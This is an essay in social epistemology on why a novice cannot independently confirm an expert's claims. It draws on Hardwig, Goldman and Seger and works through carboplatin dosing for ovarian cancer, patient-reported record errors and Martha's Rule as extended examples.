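# Why a Novice Cannot Independently Confirm an Expert's Claims

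## What is an epistemically imbalanced relationship?

People believe many things because someone who knows more than they do told them. They believe doctors about their illnesses and mechanics about their cars, and some now believe AI systems about both. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and reasonable belief, ask what entitles people to do this. The question is hardest when the person seeking advice cannot check it.

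Seger (2022), in *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust*, a Cambridge dissertation, describes a physician who outlines the drugs, doses and timings of a cancer treatment regime to a patient, who must decide whether to believe that the regime is right for her. For example, the standard drug treatment for advanced ovarian cancer combines carboplatin and paclitaxel. The review *Current strategies for the targeted treatment of high-grade serous epithelial ovarian cancer* gives the doses as "AUC 5" for carboplatin and 175 milligrams per square metre of body surface for paclitaxel, with the paclitaxel given over three hours every 21 days. A patient can write all of this down and still be unable to tell whether it is correct.

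She might look up the official guideline and find that her regime matches it, but this would give her only limited confirmation that it is right for her. According to *Implementation of quality indicators for ovarian cancer in gynecological cancer centers*, 75.1% of patients with advanced disease in certified German centres received the standard pair of drugs in 2024 (2,959 of 3,941). The remaining quarter were not all treated in error, since frailty, nerve damage or an allergy can make another treatment appropriate. Whether this patient needs a different treatment is again a medical question.

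### The definition and its limits

Seger calls a relationship epistemically imbalanced when the source of information has abilities, resources and ways of reasoning that lead to conclusions the recipient is "unable to access, reproduce, or in some cases, comprehend on her own". The relationship between physician and patient is one example. Seger applies the term to human experts and the novices who seek their advice, and to AI systems and their users. Her dissertation is mainly about AI users, and it uses the novice and human expert as a model for them. She also connects this imbalance to what she and her colleagues call epistemic security, the condition of a society whose members can reliably identify true information or trustworthy sources of it.

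The three verbs in the definition describe different failures, and *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985), an influential paper on relying on experts, gives examples of each. A layman who wants to test a statement in astronomy cannot get hold of an observatory, so he has access to the conclusion only through the astronomer. Even with an observatory, he could not reproduce her result because he would not know how to work the instruments, and if his own observation disagreed with hers, he would be right to blame himself. (Hardwig borrows the observatory example from Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch.) Hardwig uses himself as the example of failed comprehension. He believes that relativity physics is correct, but he could not master first-year calculus and cannot read the books and articles that support the theory.

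The words "on her own" matter because the patient does have the conclusion once the physician has told her. She may fully understand that she should have infusions three weeks apart, but she cannot reason from the evidence to that conclusion herself. A patient can therefore be on the weaker side of the imbalance even if she understands everything the physician says.

Learning from someone better informed does not always involve this kind of imbalance. When a service-station attendant checks Hardwig's oil and tells him that it is fine, Hardwig believes him but would not call him an expert. Hardwig lacks a fact that he could find by lifting the bonnet himself. An eyewitness is harder to classify. A juror cannot go back and watch the crime, so in a sense she cannot reproduce the witness's conclusion, but the witness has no special skill. Goldman (2001) allows in *Experts* that one might loosely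 call the witness an expert. Still, a juror can assess a witness more easily than a patient can assess an oncologist. The juror can find out whether the witness was at the scene and whether his eyesight is good, and she needs no training to see why both matter, but it is much less clear what the patient should find out about the oncologist.

The imbalance holds only within a domain. Hardwig believes, without possessing the evidence, that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburetor needs rebuilding. An oncologist could give him the evidence for the first belief, but she would probably be as much a novice as he is about carburetors.

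Epistemic imbalance comes in degrees. Goldman notes that some novices know not much less than some experts, and that a novice could in principle train to become an expert. He sets that possibility aside because a lack of time, money or ability will prevent the novices he has in mind from doing so before they have to decide. The word "unable" in Seger's definition is best read in a similar way, as unable in the time available. For example, a patient who could qualify as an oncologist in ten years is still unable to check a treatment plan that starts on Monday.

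### Justification, testimony, defeaters and deference

A belief is justified when it is reasonable to hold, which on one prominent view means that the believer has a good reason for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* gives the example of someone who believes that the sky is blue because he read it in his horoscope. His belief is true but unjustified. A justified belief can also be false. A physicist in the late 1700s had excellent reasons to believe Newton's physics, which Einstein later showed to be wrong. Similarly, a patient may be right about her regime by luck, or justified in believing a physician who turns out to be mistaken.

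Some philosophers think a belief is justified only if the believer has conscious access to her reasons for it. Others think it is enough that the belief was formed in a way that makes it likely to be true, whether or not she can tell. On the latter view, a patient with an excellent physician might be justified in believing him without being able to say why. Goldman tries to stay neutral, but he points out that a hearer who must choose between conflicting speakers cannot appeal to a justification that only a speaker has, and must rely on his own resources. The same seems to hold for a patient who has heard from only one physician and wants to know whether to believe him.

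In philosophy, testimony is any statement that one person offers another as true, though some philosophers define it more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* contrasts C. A. J. Coady's proposal that a speaker testifies only if she has the competence, authority or credentials to state the truth on the matter with Elizabeth Fricker's proposal to put no restriction on the subject or on the speaker's relation to it. The broad definition suits the patient's problem better because a novice has yet to establish the speaker's competence. Under that definition, the physician's verdict is testimony, and so is every step of any explanation she adds.

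A person can also lose a justification she once had if she encounters a defeater, which is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. In the stock example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, someone looks at a widget, believes that it is blue, and then comes to believe that a blue light is shining on it. Even if the widget really is blue, its appearance no longer justifies his belief. In Goldman's example about testimony, a driver rests in his parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of passing cars. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded.

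Epistemologists disagree about whether a hearer needs positive reasons to trust a speaker or may trust him unless she has reason not to. Goldman thinks we can study experts without settling this, because on either view evidence about the speaker can strengthen or destroy the hearer's justification for believing him.

Deferring to an expert means believing something because she believes it, without assessing her reasons. A patient who takes prescribed drugs while privately doubting them complies with her physician but does not defer to her, because deference in this sense concerns belief. Philosophers disagree about how far deference should go. In his survey chapter *Experts*, Grundmann holds that treating someone as an authority means accepting any judgment she makes in her domain, whatever other reasons one has. He acknowledges the rival view of Jennifer Lackey, who sees experts as advisers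 whose word is strong evidence.

### Experts, real and reputed

Goldman defines an expert in terms of truth. An expert in a domain must have more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. She must also have a substantial body of true beliefs, because someone who merely avoids a few common errors in a domain where nearly everyone is wrong is still no expert. Goldman concedes that this threshold is very vague. Finally, an expert must be able to use the relevant part of what she knows to work out true answers to new questions, or find them with the help of outside instruments and data. An oncologist, for example, needs this skill daily because textbooks don't fully describe each new patient.

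Critics have examined most of these clauses. The option of having fewer false beliefs fares worst. Croce, in *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, imagines a herbalist who suspends judgment about everything to do with conventional medical trials. She has no false beliefs about an experimental cancer drug, while the oncologists testing it probably have some, but nobody would consult her about it. The threshold is more controversial. David Coady would drop it and count anyone much better informed than the rest of her community as an expert there. Grundmann keeps it, arguing that the phrenologist Franz Gall was never an expert because nobody can competently judge a personality from the shape of a skull. The threshold seems indispensable for a patient, at least, since a healer who knows a little more about tumours than she does is not yet a reliable source on doses.

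In another of Grundmann's cases, Max knows no advanced mathematics, but his close friend is a world-famous mathematician who immediately answers any question he asks. Max can collect far more mathematical truths than most people, but he is still not an expert because he cannot do any of the mathematics himself. Similarly, a patient remains a novice however many true statements she collects from her physician.

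Other definitions identify experts by what they can do. On novice-oriented accounts, an expert can help laypeople solve problems that they could not solve alone. Croce prefers a research-oriented account, on which an expert can contribute to the progress of her discipline. Grundmann rejects both accounts because an expert may be very bad at teaching, and a wine connoisseur can be an expert without having a science to advance. Goldman's 2001 definition also suits the present question better because it leaves open whether the novice benefits from the expert at all.

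If truth makes someone an expert, then one must know the truth to be certain who is an expert. Hardwig therefore ties expertise to sustained and systematic inquiry, which he thinks is easier to recognise. Goldman accepts the difficulty and distinguishes actual experts from reputational experts, who are widely believed to be experts whether or not they are. A charlatan can be a reputational expert without having the knowledge, and a genius may have it and go unrecognised. A patient first encounters a doctor's reputation, through her title and the hospital where she works.

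### Esoteric and exoteric statements

Goldman also classifies an expert's statements by whether a novice can assess their truth from her present position. Those she can assess are exoteric for her, and those she cannot are esoteric. He distinguishes two kinds of esoteric statement. The novice cannot assess a semantically esoteric statement because she does not understand it, usually because of its technical vocabulary. She understands an epistemically esoteric statement but still cannot assess it.

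The ovarian cancer regimen contains all of these. "Carboplatin at AUC 5" is semantically esoteric for most patients. If someone explains to a patient that AUC stands for area under the curve, a measure of how much of the drug the body is exposed to over time, she can understand the claim that 5 is the right value but still can't tell whether it is true. The statement has gone from semantically to epistemically esoteric for her. By contrast, she can check "The paclitaxel infusion takes three hours" with a watch.

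She can check it only once the infusion is under way, though. Goldman first places exoteric statements outside the expert's domain, but later adds that a statement is esoteric or exoteric only relative to a position, so laypeople may later be able to assess a statement they cannot assess today. The patient will not be able to assess every part of the regime this way. *Current strategies for the targeted treatment of high-grade serous epithelial ovarian cancer* cites relapse rates of 70 to 80% within two years in the long-term follow-up of the studies behind the standard treatment, so a patient whose cancer returns cannot conclude from this that her physician chose wrongly.

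### The doctor and the pretender

Plato raised this problem long before Seger named it. In *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The question comes up in a discussion of temperance, which Socrates' companion Critias has defined as a "science of science", a knowledge of knowledge itself and nothing else. Socrates argues that such knowledge would not help. Medicine differs from other sciences in being about health and disease, so anyone who wants to test a doctor must examine him on those, judging whether what he says is true and whether what he does is right. That requires the medical art, so only another doctor can expose the pretender.

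Critias' definition is peculiar, but Socrates' argument applies to any layman. Its weak point is the premise that the only way to examine a doctor is to examine him in medicine. The juror learned something about the witness from his eyesight without having seen the crime. If a patient can learn something comparable about a physician, Socrates' conclusion does not follow.

Goldman asks a later version of this question, which is whether novices can justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts over the other "while remaining novices". Seger uses almost the same phrase about a novice and a single expert claim. The phrase rules out the obvious remedy of having the patient study medicine. Seger doubts that an explanation from the physician would help much either, since a patient without the expertise is unlikely to recognise good evidence as supporting the claim. The problem is therefore how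 a novice can gain justification for believing an expert while remaining a novice.

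## Why can the novice not check the expert's claim herself?

A patient who doubts her physician may be in the position of Hardwig's layman, who cannot check an expert's claim himself. He has no evidence of his own because he has not carried out the inquiry that would provide it. He is not competent to repeat the expert's inquiry, and perhaps never could be. Nor can he look for faults in the expert's evidence, because he cannot assess its merits and may not even understand it or see how it supports her conclusion.

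### Hardwig's four conditions

Suppose the physician tells the patient that carboplatin and paclitaxel are the right drugs for her. The patient did not run the trials that compared these drugs with others, and she has never looked at her tumour under a microscope, so she has no evidence of her own with which to check the physician's claim. She could not gather any either. She would not be able to interpret what she saw through the microscope, just as Hardwig's layman could not in the observatory, and she could not run a clinical trial at all.

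She could instead ask to see the trial reports. Hardwig thinks he could understand studies of how mass media affect voters but could not judge their quality, because he does not know the issues in social science research methods. The patient may likewise understand that women on one combination of drugs lived longer than women on another, but she still cannot say whether the trial included enough women, or whether they were similar enough to her. Other parts of the report may be semantically esoteric for her, so she cannot look for faults in them.

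Hardwig believes that a layman in this position can still be justified in believing the expert. If Hardwig is right, the justification has to come from something other than checking the claim.

### Missing defeaters

According to Goldman, the novice usually lacks some or all of the premises of the expert's argument, and she is badly placed to judge how strongly they support the conclusion. She is also unaware of many or most of the defeaters that bear on the argument, and of what he calls "defeater-defeaters", which cancel a defeater's effect.

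The dose of carboplatin shows how much this last kind of ignorance matters. Oncologists commonly calculate it with the Calvert formula, which uses the target AUC and the rate at which the patient's kidneys filter her blood:

dose (mg) = target AUC × (filtration rate in ml/min + 25)

With a target of 5 and a filtration rate of 90, the dose is 5 × 115, or 575 milligrams. The patient can check the multiplication. If the physician adds that the kidneys remove most of the drug from the body, the patient can also see why the filtration rate belongs in the formula, and the argument looks complete.

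However, hospitals usually estimate the filtration rate from the amount of creatinine, a waste product of muscle, in the blood. A patient who has lost a lot of muscle produces less creatinine, so her kidneys can appear to work better than they do, and the formula gives too high a dose. Her muscle loss is a defeater for the claim that she needs 575 milligrams. A direct measurement might then show that her filtration rate really is 90. This would be a defeater-defeater, and the original dose would stand. A patient who has never heard of creatinine would find the calculation equally convincing in all three situations.

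Goldman does not rank the novice's deficits, but her ignorance of defeaters seems the hardest to remedy. The patient can notice that a premise is missing and ask for it, for example by asking where the 90 came from. A defeater is not part of the argument, so its absence leaves no gap for her to notice. The physician could list all the defeaters she has ruled out, but the patient would have to take the physician's word for each one and could not tell whether the list was complete. Unlike a valid mathematical proof, an argument about what will help a particular patient can usually be undone by further information even if its premises are true.

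The same ignorance makes it hard for the patient to evaluate her own objections. Suppose she knows that her kidneys are weak and objects that a target of 5 is too high for her. She may be right, but the formula already allows for weak kidneys, since at a filtration rate of 40 it gives only 325 milligrams, and she may not know whether that allowance is enough. Hardwig accepts that a layman can raise a devastating objection, but he thinks that only someone with the expert's training can accurately judge whether it is devastating, and that the layman may have to accept that his objection is bad even though it still seems good to him.

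### Studying, reading up and asking someone else

Learning enough medicine to judge for herself would not show how the patient can be justified while she remains a novice, and it would leave her a novice about nearly everything else. Even as a trained oncologist, she would depend on the chemists who made the carboplatin and the engineers who built the infusion pump. Hardwig grants that a talented person might escape dependence on any given expert, and says that he chooses where to be independent himself. But nobody can do this for all of her beliefs, because everyone has more beliefs than she can become fully informed about. Hardwig traces the appeal of judging for oneself to an ideal of rationality that he finds in Kant's maxim to "think for oneself", and he considers this ideal romantic and unrealistic.

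Hardwig warns that someone who tried to be independent on every subject would end up with beliefs that are "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested" and therefore irrational. In a footnote he applies this to a patient who has received conflicting medical opinions. He says she should not make her own diagnosis, with or without reading up a little first. The carboplatin example suggests why. In a weekend of reading, she could easily learn the formula without learning about muscle loss, and she might then be more confident in a wrong dose than she was before.

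This is a good argument against replacing the physician's judgment with her own, but she can still read to ask better questions. Hardwig himself thinks the right questions might expose a few quacks, though only the more obvious ones. He would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm a suspicion that his own doctor was incompetent.

The patient might also ask a second oncologist, who can work out the dose herself, notice the muscle loss and order a better kidney test. Goldman, following the philosopher Philip Kitcher, points out that experts can evaluate one another by using their own opinions about the subject. But the patient still has to believe the second oncologist. In Hardwig's formula, she has good reasons to believe that one expert has good reasons to believe that another expert has good reasons for the claim. Hardwig concludes that someone who consults a further expert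 has "only extended and refined" their reliance on experts.

A second opinion may help the patient a great deal, since it can catch a mistake, and agreement between experts can itself be evidence. But the patient still has not checked the dose herself, and if the two oncologists disagree about it, she cannot settle the disagreement by redoing their work.

### Experts are novices too

Experts have not checked everything for themselves either. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics paper on the production of charmed particles, which are subatomic particles that decay almost immediately. It is three and a half pages long and has 99 authors. One of them, William Bugg, explained to Hardwig how such an experiment works. The team spent about 50 person-years making equipment and improving the accelerator. About 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups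 shared the analysis, looking at more than two million pictures and measuring 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 that involved charmed particles. One group analysed about a third of the data, which took about 60 person-years.

According to Bugg, no single university or national laboratory could have done the experiment, let alone one person. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues got a given number in the paper. More time would not have helped, because the work required different kinds of training. All the authors were experimentalists, so none of them could have made the changes to physical theory that their results might require. Most theorists could not have conducted the experiment, and neither group could have designed and built the equipment. An author reading some parts of his own paper is therefore in much the same position as the patient reading a trial report.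 It would also have been pointless for one physicist to try to repeat the whole experiment, since Bugg expected another team to have a considerably better technique within three years.

Hardwig calls this example extreme, though not all that extreme for particle physics. He counted 42 articles on elementary particles and fields that *Physical Review Letters* published in three months of 1983, and only five had a single author. He adds that scientists in general do not repeat one another's experiments unless the experiment is important and something about it seems fishy. The patient's oncologist likewise takes the word of pathologists, statisticians and the people who ran the trials. But she can check some of what they tell her, and she has a better idea than her patient of what needs checking.

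### Laypeople who catch mistakes

Patients do catch their physicians' mistakes, which is the strongest evidence against this pessimism. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of patients at three American health systems that let them read their clinicians' visit notes. Of the 22,889 respondents who had read at least one note, 21% reported finding a mistake, and 42% of those considered it serious. One cancer patient noticed that the summary of a pathology report listed two lymph nodes to which the cancer had spread, while the detailed report listed three. The physician had read only the summary. The patient said that pointing out the discrepancy changed the treatment plan.

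Experience seems to help patients notice mistakes in their notes. Patients in fair or poor health were about 1.9 times as likely as healthier ones to report a serious mistake, and those who had read four or more notes were about three times as likely as those who had read one. Among respondents who worked in health care, 31% reported a mistake of some kind, compared with 19% of the others.

These figures do not directly measure skill. Bell and colleagues did not verify the reports, and they acknowledge that some may reflect disagreements with a clinician. Patients who read more notes have more mistakes to find, and patients with complicated illnesses may too. It is also unclear how many errors patients miss. In a smaller survey, *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, 26 of 210 patients identified errors in their records, but the researchers could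 not find out how many errors the records contained.

Many of the mistakes were in statements the patient was well placed to check. Of the 356 very serious mistakes that Bell and colleagues could classify, 24% concerned the patient's medical history. In another 6.5% the notes were about the wrong patient, and in 3.4% they confused left and right. A pianist who had made an appointment because of hand pain read in the notes that there was none. Spotting that mistake required no medical training. The patient with the lymph nodes had a harder task, because she had to read two versions of a technical document and realise that the discrepancy mattered, but she did not have to examine any tissue.

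Her case does count against one of Hardwig's stronger claims, that a layman "cannot have sufficiently good reasons not to believe" what an acknowledged expert tells him. She had an excellent reason not to believe that there were two positive nodes, and she had a defeater for the treatment plan, which her physician did not have. But finding a mistake is easier than confirming that there are none. One false premise was enough to cast doubt on the plan. To confirm it, she would have needed all the premises, an understanding of how they supported the plan, and some assurance that no other defeater remained. If the two reports had agreed, she would have known that her physician had the right number of nodes, but not that he had chosen the right treatment.

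Families can also notice things that hospital staff miss. Martha Mills injured her pancreas falling off her bike at 13 and died in 2021 after developing sepsis in hospital. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (2026) reports that nobody responded to her family's concerns about her worsening condition. A coroner ruled in 2022 that she would probably have survived if she had gone to intensive care earlier. Under Martha's Rule, patients and families in English hospitals can now request a rapid review if they think a patient is getting worse and staff are not responding.

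NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) reports 13,481 calls from September 2024 to March 2026, 72% of them from families and carers. Acute deterioration was the concern in 60% of calls from staff, compared with 29% of calls from families. Training probably explains part of that difference, but families also called about other problems, such as poor communication, so the other 71% of their calls were not all false alarms.

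Hospitals also monitor patients with an early warning score, which they calculate from measurements such as heart rate and temperature. From June 2025 they recorded whether the latest score before each deterioration call would have triggered a review without the call. In 81% of cases with a score, it would not have triggered one, and 69% of those calls led to a transfer or another change in treatment. NHS England advises caution with these figures. They include calls from staff and leave out every patient whose score triggered a review without a call. They therefore cannot show that relatives are better than the score at detecting deterioration, but they suggest that callers notice some cases the score misses.

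A mother who has known her daughter for 13 years may be able to judge as well as a nurse, or better, whether the girl is more confused than she was yesterday. But she is still a novice about what is causing the confusion and how to treat it. When she invokes Martha's Rule, other clinicians examine her daughter and decide whether the girl needs intensive care.

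## Why does an explanation not give the novice justification?

A patient who cannot check her physician's claim can still ask the physician to explain it, and so learn some of the physician's reasons. But, as Seger points out, she is unlikely to recognise strong evidence when the physician gives it to her in full. If the physician simplifies the explanation until she can follow every step, it usually leaves out what made the evidence strong and so proves too little.

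### Direct argumentative justification

The patient is hoping to get what Goldman calls direct argumentative justification. A hearer has this for a conclusion if she is justified in believing an argument's premises and in believing that they strongly support the conclusion. A speaker can help her get it. If a friend points out that the pharmacy closes at six and that it is now ten past, the patient can check the sign and the clock and work out for herself that the pharmacy is closed. She then no longer has to take her friend's word for any part of the argument.

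The physician might explain the cancer regime in detail, going through the trials, the survival figures and her reasons for thinking that this patient resembles the women who took part. Her premises may be true and strongly support the regime, and another oncologist who overheard them might become directly justified in believing that it is right. The patient hears the same words but does not gain this justification, because she cannot assess most of the premises or tell how strongly they support the conclusion. As Goldman notes, a novice can hear an expert's premises without sharing the expert's justification for believing them.

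If the physician simplifies her explanation by leaving out premises, those that remain no longer support her conclusion. Suppose she says only that carboplatin works against ovarian cancer and that the patient's kidneys are healthy. Even if the patient had good grounds for believing both statements, neither she nor an oncologist could infer from them that she needs 600 milligrams rather than 500. The physician could instead replace the missing premises with a single statement, such as "this is the best dose for someone with kidneys like yours". The conclusion would then follow, but the patient's only justification for believing that statement would be that the physician said it.

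Not every explanation has to fail in one of these ways. A novice can quickly check some answers, and Goldman claims only that esoteric statements make up a "hefty portion" of an expert's premises. The dilemma is more serious when more of the explanation is esoteric. The carboplatin dose is a fair test because its explanation is unusually short and partly arithmetic.

### Explaining a dose of 600 milligrams

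Suppose the physician tells the patient that she needs 600 milligrams of carboplatin. The physician explains that she used the Calvert formula with a target AUC of 5 and a kidney filtration rate (GFR) of 95, so the dose is 5 × (95 + 25).

The physician could also explain why the formula has this shape. At any moment, the body removes the drug at a rate equal to its concentration multiplied by the clearance, the volume of plasma cleared of the drug each minute. Over the whole time the drug is in the body, the concentration adds up to the AUC, so the amount removed adds up to the AUC multiplied by the clearance. The body eventually removes all of the drug, so this total equals the dose. The formula estimates the clearance as the GFR, for removal by the kidneys, plus 25 for removal by other routes.

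A patient who remembers some school mathematics may follow all of this. She then has direct argumentative justification for believing that if carboplatin is the right drug, 5 is the right target, her GFR is 95 and the formula estimates clearance well, then 600 milligrams is the right dose. But the physician's claim was unconditional, and the patient cannot check any of the four conditions.

According to an intravenous drug handbook from Skyscape, the physician who orders the drug chooses the target AUC and supplies the kidney figure, and the pharmacist does the calculation. The patient can therefore check only the calculation, which the physician leaves to someone else. Other physicians have chosen a different target. Another drug reference that Skyscape carries describes a trial in 792 women with ovarian cancer in which those on carboplatin had a target of 7.5, with the same dose of paclitaxel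 that this patient is getting. That target would give her 900 milligrams. There may be excellent reasons why 5 suits her better, but she would have to take those on trust as well.

The patient's GFR figure depends on the method the hospital used, and hearing "95" doesn't tell her which method that was. According to PrescriberPoint's *Get your patient on Carboplatin*, researchers in the studies behind the formula measured GFR by tracking how fast the kidneys removed a radioactive tracer. QxMD's online calculator, *Carboplatin AUC Dosing (Calvert)*, estimates it with the Cockcroft-Gault formula, and the trial with the higher target used another formula.

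Medical Algorithms' *Method of Calvert et al for Dosing Carboplatin* gives an earlier version of the formula, in which the dose was the target AUC × (1.2 × GFR + 20). Both this version and the present one multiply the target by an estimate of clearance, so the reasoning for that shape applies to both. The patient would need clinical data to know which is better.

The explanation of the dose also assumes that carboplatin is the right drug. The trial in 792 women compared carboplatin with an older drug, cisplatin, to establish that the carboplatin regimen was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. To justify choosing carboplatin on the basis of this trial, the physician would have to explain that design, and the patient would have to judge whether the margin was acceptable.

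| What the physician might have used | Calculation | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Target 5, GFR 95, present formula | 5 × (95 + 25) | 600 mg |
| The target from the trial | 7.5 × (95 + 25) | 900 mg |
| A GFR of 60 | 5 × (60 + 25) | 425 mg |
| The earlier formula | 5 × (1.2 × 95 + 20) | 670 mg |

The arithmetic is correct in every row. If the physician had presented any of the last three calculations as confidently as the first, the patient would have had no more reason to object to it than to the first.

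### The steps of an explanation are testimony

The evidence in a physician's explanation, such as "your GFR is 95", is also the physician's testimony. A patient who cannot assess that evidence must take several statements on trust instead of one. The explanation feels different from a bare verdict because it seems to give her evidence.

The philosopher Tyler Burge holds that a hearer is entitled to believe a speaker unless she has reason not to. If he is right, the patient may accept the target, the GFR and the formula on the physician's word and work out the dose from them. But she was equally entitled to accept the 600 milligrams when the physician first mentioned it. If Burge is wrong and she first needs evidence that the physician is reliable, she needs it for the steps as well as the dose. Either way, the explanation itself gives her no reason to trust the physician.

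Relying on the steps can even give her less justification than she might expect. If she thinks the drug, the target, the GFR and the formula each independently have a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is only about 81%. The dose might still be right if more than one were wrong, since errors can cancel out, but she could hardly count on that.

The steps in an explanation also tend to be wrong when the conclusion is wrong. A physician who has overlooked her patient's muscle loss will sincerely report a GFR that is too high and, though her arithmetic is correct, calculate the wrong dose from it. Her explanation will be coherent because it gives the same reasons that misled her.

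### How far should a convincing explanation move her?

Perhaps physicians who are right are at least somewhat more likely to sound convincing. The explanation would then be evidence for the claim even though the patient cannot assess its steps. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the size of the effect:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of a convincing explanation if the claim is right ÷ chance of one if it is wrong)

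Suppose the physician's claim has an 80% probability of being right, or odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that the patient finds experts convincing 90% of the time when they are right and 80% of the time when they are wrong. Hearing a convincing explanation then multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125. This raises the odds to 4.5 to 1 and the probability to about 82%.

Suppose another listener hears the same explanation. She is just as likely to accept an explanation from an expert who is right, but would accept one from an expert who is wrong only 10% of the time. When she accepts this explanation, the odds that the expert is right are multiplied by nine. They become 36 to 1, a probability of about 97%. She gains so much more because she would have noticed most faulty explanations, which takes knowledge that a novice lacks.

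The patient learns more when the explanation fails to convince her. An expert who is right fails to convince her 10% of the time and one who is wrong fails 20% of the time, so the odds that the expert is right halve to 2 to 1 and the probability drops to 67%. But on these figures, she would find the explanation unconvincing only 12% of the time.

Right experts may not be more convincing than wrong ones. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) argues that arguments which sound good to laypeople show familiarity with a subject and skill in rhetoric, and that well-prepared debaters will outshine real experts who lack that skill. He is thinking of public disputes, such as those over climate change. A medical consultation is less adversarial, and most physicians are not trying to win anything. But if wrong experts were convincing 90% of the time and right ones 80%,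 a convincing explanation should lower a patient's confidence that the physician is right from 80% to about 78%.

Novices also differ in how competently they assess a message's content and source, as Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) point out in *Non experts*. Drawing on Hugo Mercier's review of the psychological evidence, they explain that people can assess content by comparing it with what they already believe and by judging whether the arguments for it are strong. Both methods could help a patient who is a nurse, but a patient with mistaken beliefs about chemotherapy may find a wrong explanation more plausible than a right one. There is no single figure for how often novices accept bad explanations, and the invented 80% could be far too high for some patients. Experiments can measure how well people assess explanations.

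### What explanations are good for

Experts still have reason to tell novices what they know, even though an explanation does not give the novice justification. *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* (Moore 2018) cites a 1961 survey suggesting that 90% of doctors who diagnosed cancer would choose not to tell the patient. A patient who does not know her diagnosis can hardly take part in decisions about her treatment.

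An explanation can help the patient understand her treatment if what the physician says is true. For example, a patient who has learned why the formula contains the GFR can work out that her dose may change if her kidneys get worse. The explanation can also keep her from being misled by some evidence. Suppose she meets another woman of the same height and weight, with the same disease, who is getting 450 milligrams. Because paclitaxel doses depend on body surface area, the patient might reasonably expect the same of carboplatin and suspect that one of them is getting the wrong dose. But if she knows the formula, she can see that a woman with a GFR of 65 and the same target would get 450 milligrams. This removes a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt that her own dose is right, although it does not show that the dose is right.

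The patient may also know things that the physician does not. If the physician mentions that the treatment includes paclitaxel, the patient can say that she once had a severe reaction to it. If the physician adds that paclitaxel can damage the nerves in the hands, the patient can say that she is a violinist and would accept a somewhat less effective treatment to avoid this. The physician could have asked about allergies and work without explaining anything, but may not have thought of every relevant question. Here the explanation makes the physician's conclusion more likely to be right for this patient without requiring her to assess the reasoning.

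Reasons also give her something specific to contest. "I don't like this plan" is hard to act on, but she can ask a second oncologist why her target is 5 when a trial used 7.5. In *All you need is…. justification*, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue that someone who wants to contest an algorithm's decision about them is better served by understanding why the decision is correct than by access to the algorithm's inner workings. That seems right about what she needs, but a novice may be unable to tell whether the reasons she receives make the decision correct.

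A novice who cannot evaluate an expert's explanation may need an ally who can. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that two common ways of explaining governments' algorithms, transparency and counterfactual explanations (which tell people what would have changed the decision), promise to empower individuals but create problematic relationships of dependence. The women's health movement, which Metzen discusses in *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency*, supports this worry but also shows what outsiders can achieve. It exposed problematic assumptions in medical research and care, and researchers and medical practitioners played an important part in it from the beginning.

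Finally, explanations let a novice catch crude errors. If the physician had written 5 × (95 + 25) = 500, the patient could have corrected her. The patient could also have objected if the physician had justified the dose by citing a kidney test the patient never had or the wrong age.

### Is this partial justification?

The patient who checks for crude errors and finds none gains some justification. Suppose again that the physician is right in 80 of 100 cases like hers. If a quarter of the 20 wrong doses result from errors the patient would notice, she will catch five. In the other 95 cases she finds nothing wrong, and the physician is right in 80 of those, or 84%. Her confidence may rise from 80% to 84%. Repeating the same checks, however carefully, should not raise it further, because the remaining 15 errors are of kinds she cannot see.

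Facts that the novice contributes can also give her some direct justification. A patient who tells her physician about an allergy, and sees the physician change the prescription because of it, is directly justified in believing that the new plan takes the allergy into account. The response may also be some evidence of the physician's competence, which would be what Goldman calls indirect argumentative justification, but that concerns the physician and not the soundness of the explanation.

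Understanding is a less secure gain, because the patient can understand how 600 follows from 5 and 95 equally well whether or not 95 is her real GFR. Finding the explanation intelligible should therefore add little to her confidence in the dose. "Partial justification" fairly describes the errors she has ruled out and the facts she has supplied, but it does not mean that she is justified in 84% of the physician's argument.

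### Can demanding explanations make experts worse?

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that requiring experts to justify themselves to non-experts can damage the expertise itself, which is worse than leaving the patient where she started or a little too confident. Many of an expert's actual reasons are not available to non-experts. An expert who must still justify her actions to them is under pressure to offer reasons they can follow, and this distorts what she says and does.

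The argument depends heavily on the claim that non-experts cannot access many of the expert's reasons. Some of these reasons can be put into words but take expertise to assess, like the trial evidence for carboplatin. Others are hard to put into words. Nguyen's example is a paediatrician who can tell at a glance, from a baby's skin tone, movement and eye contact, that it needs immediate attention. She may be right but unable to give an argument that would satisfy an outsider.

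Nguyen distinguishes several ways experts may respond to the pressure. They may deceive, as when a doctor acts on trained instinct and then records a reason that fits the official diagnostic criteria, which leaves the treatment itself unchanged. Onora O'Neill described this danger in the 2002 lectures that Nguyen builds on. If overseers can check the stated reasons independently, experts may limit themselves to actions they can defend in public. At worst, the public reasons come to guide their decisions. Nguyen illustrates the last two responses with the National Endowment for the Arts, an American funding agency that members of Congress criticised because plays it had funded did badly at the box office. The agency could consider only plays likely to sell reasonably well and choose the best of them on artistic grounds, or it could start choosing plays because they would sell.

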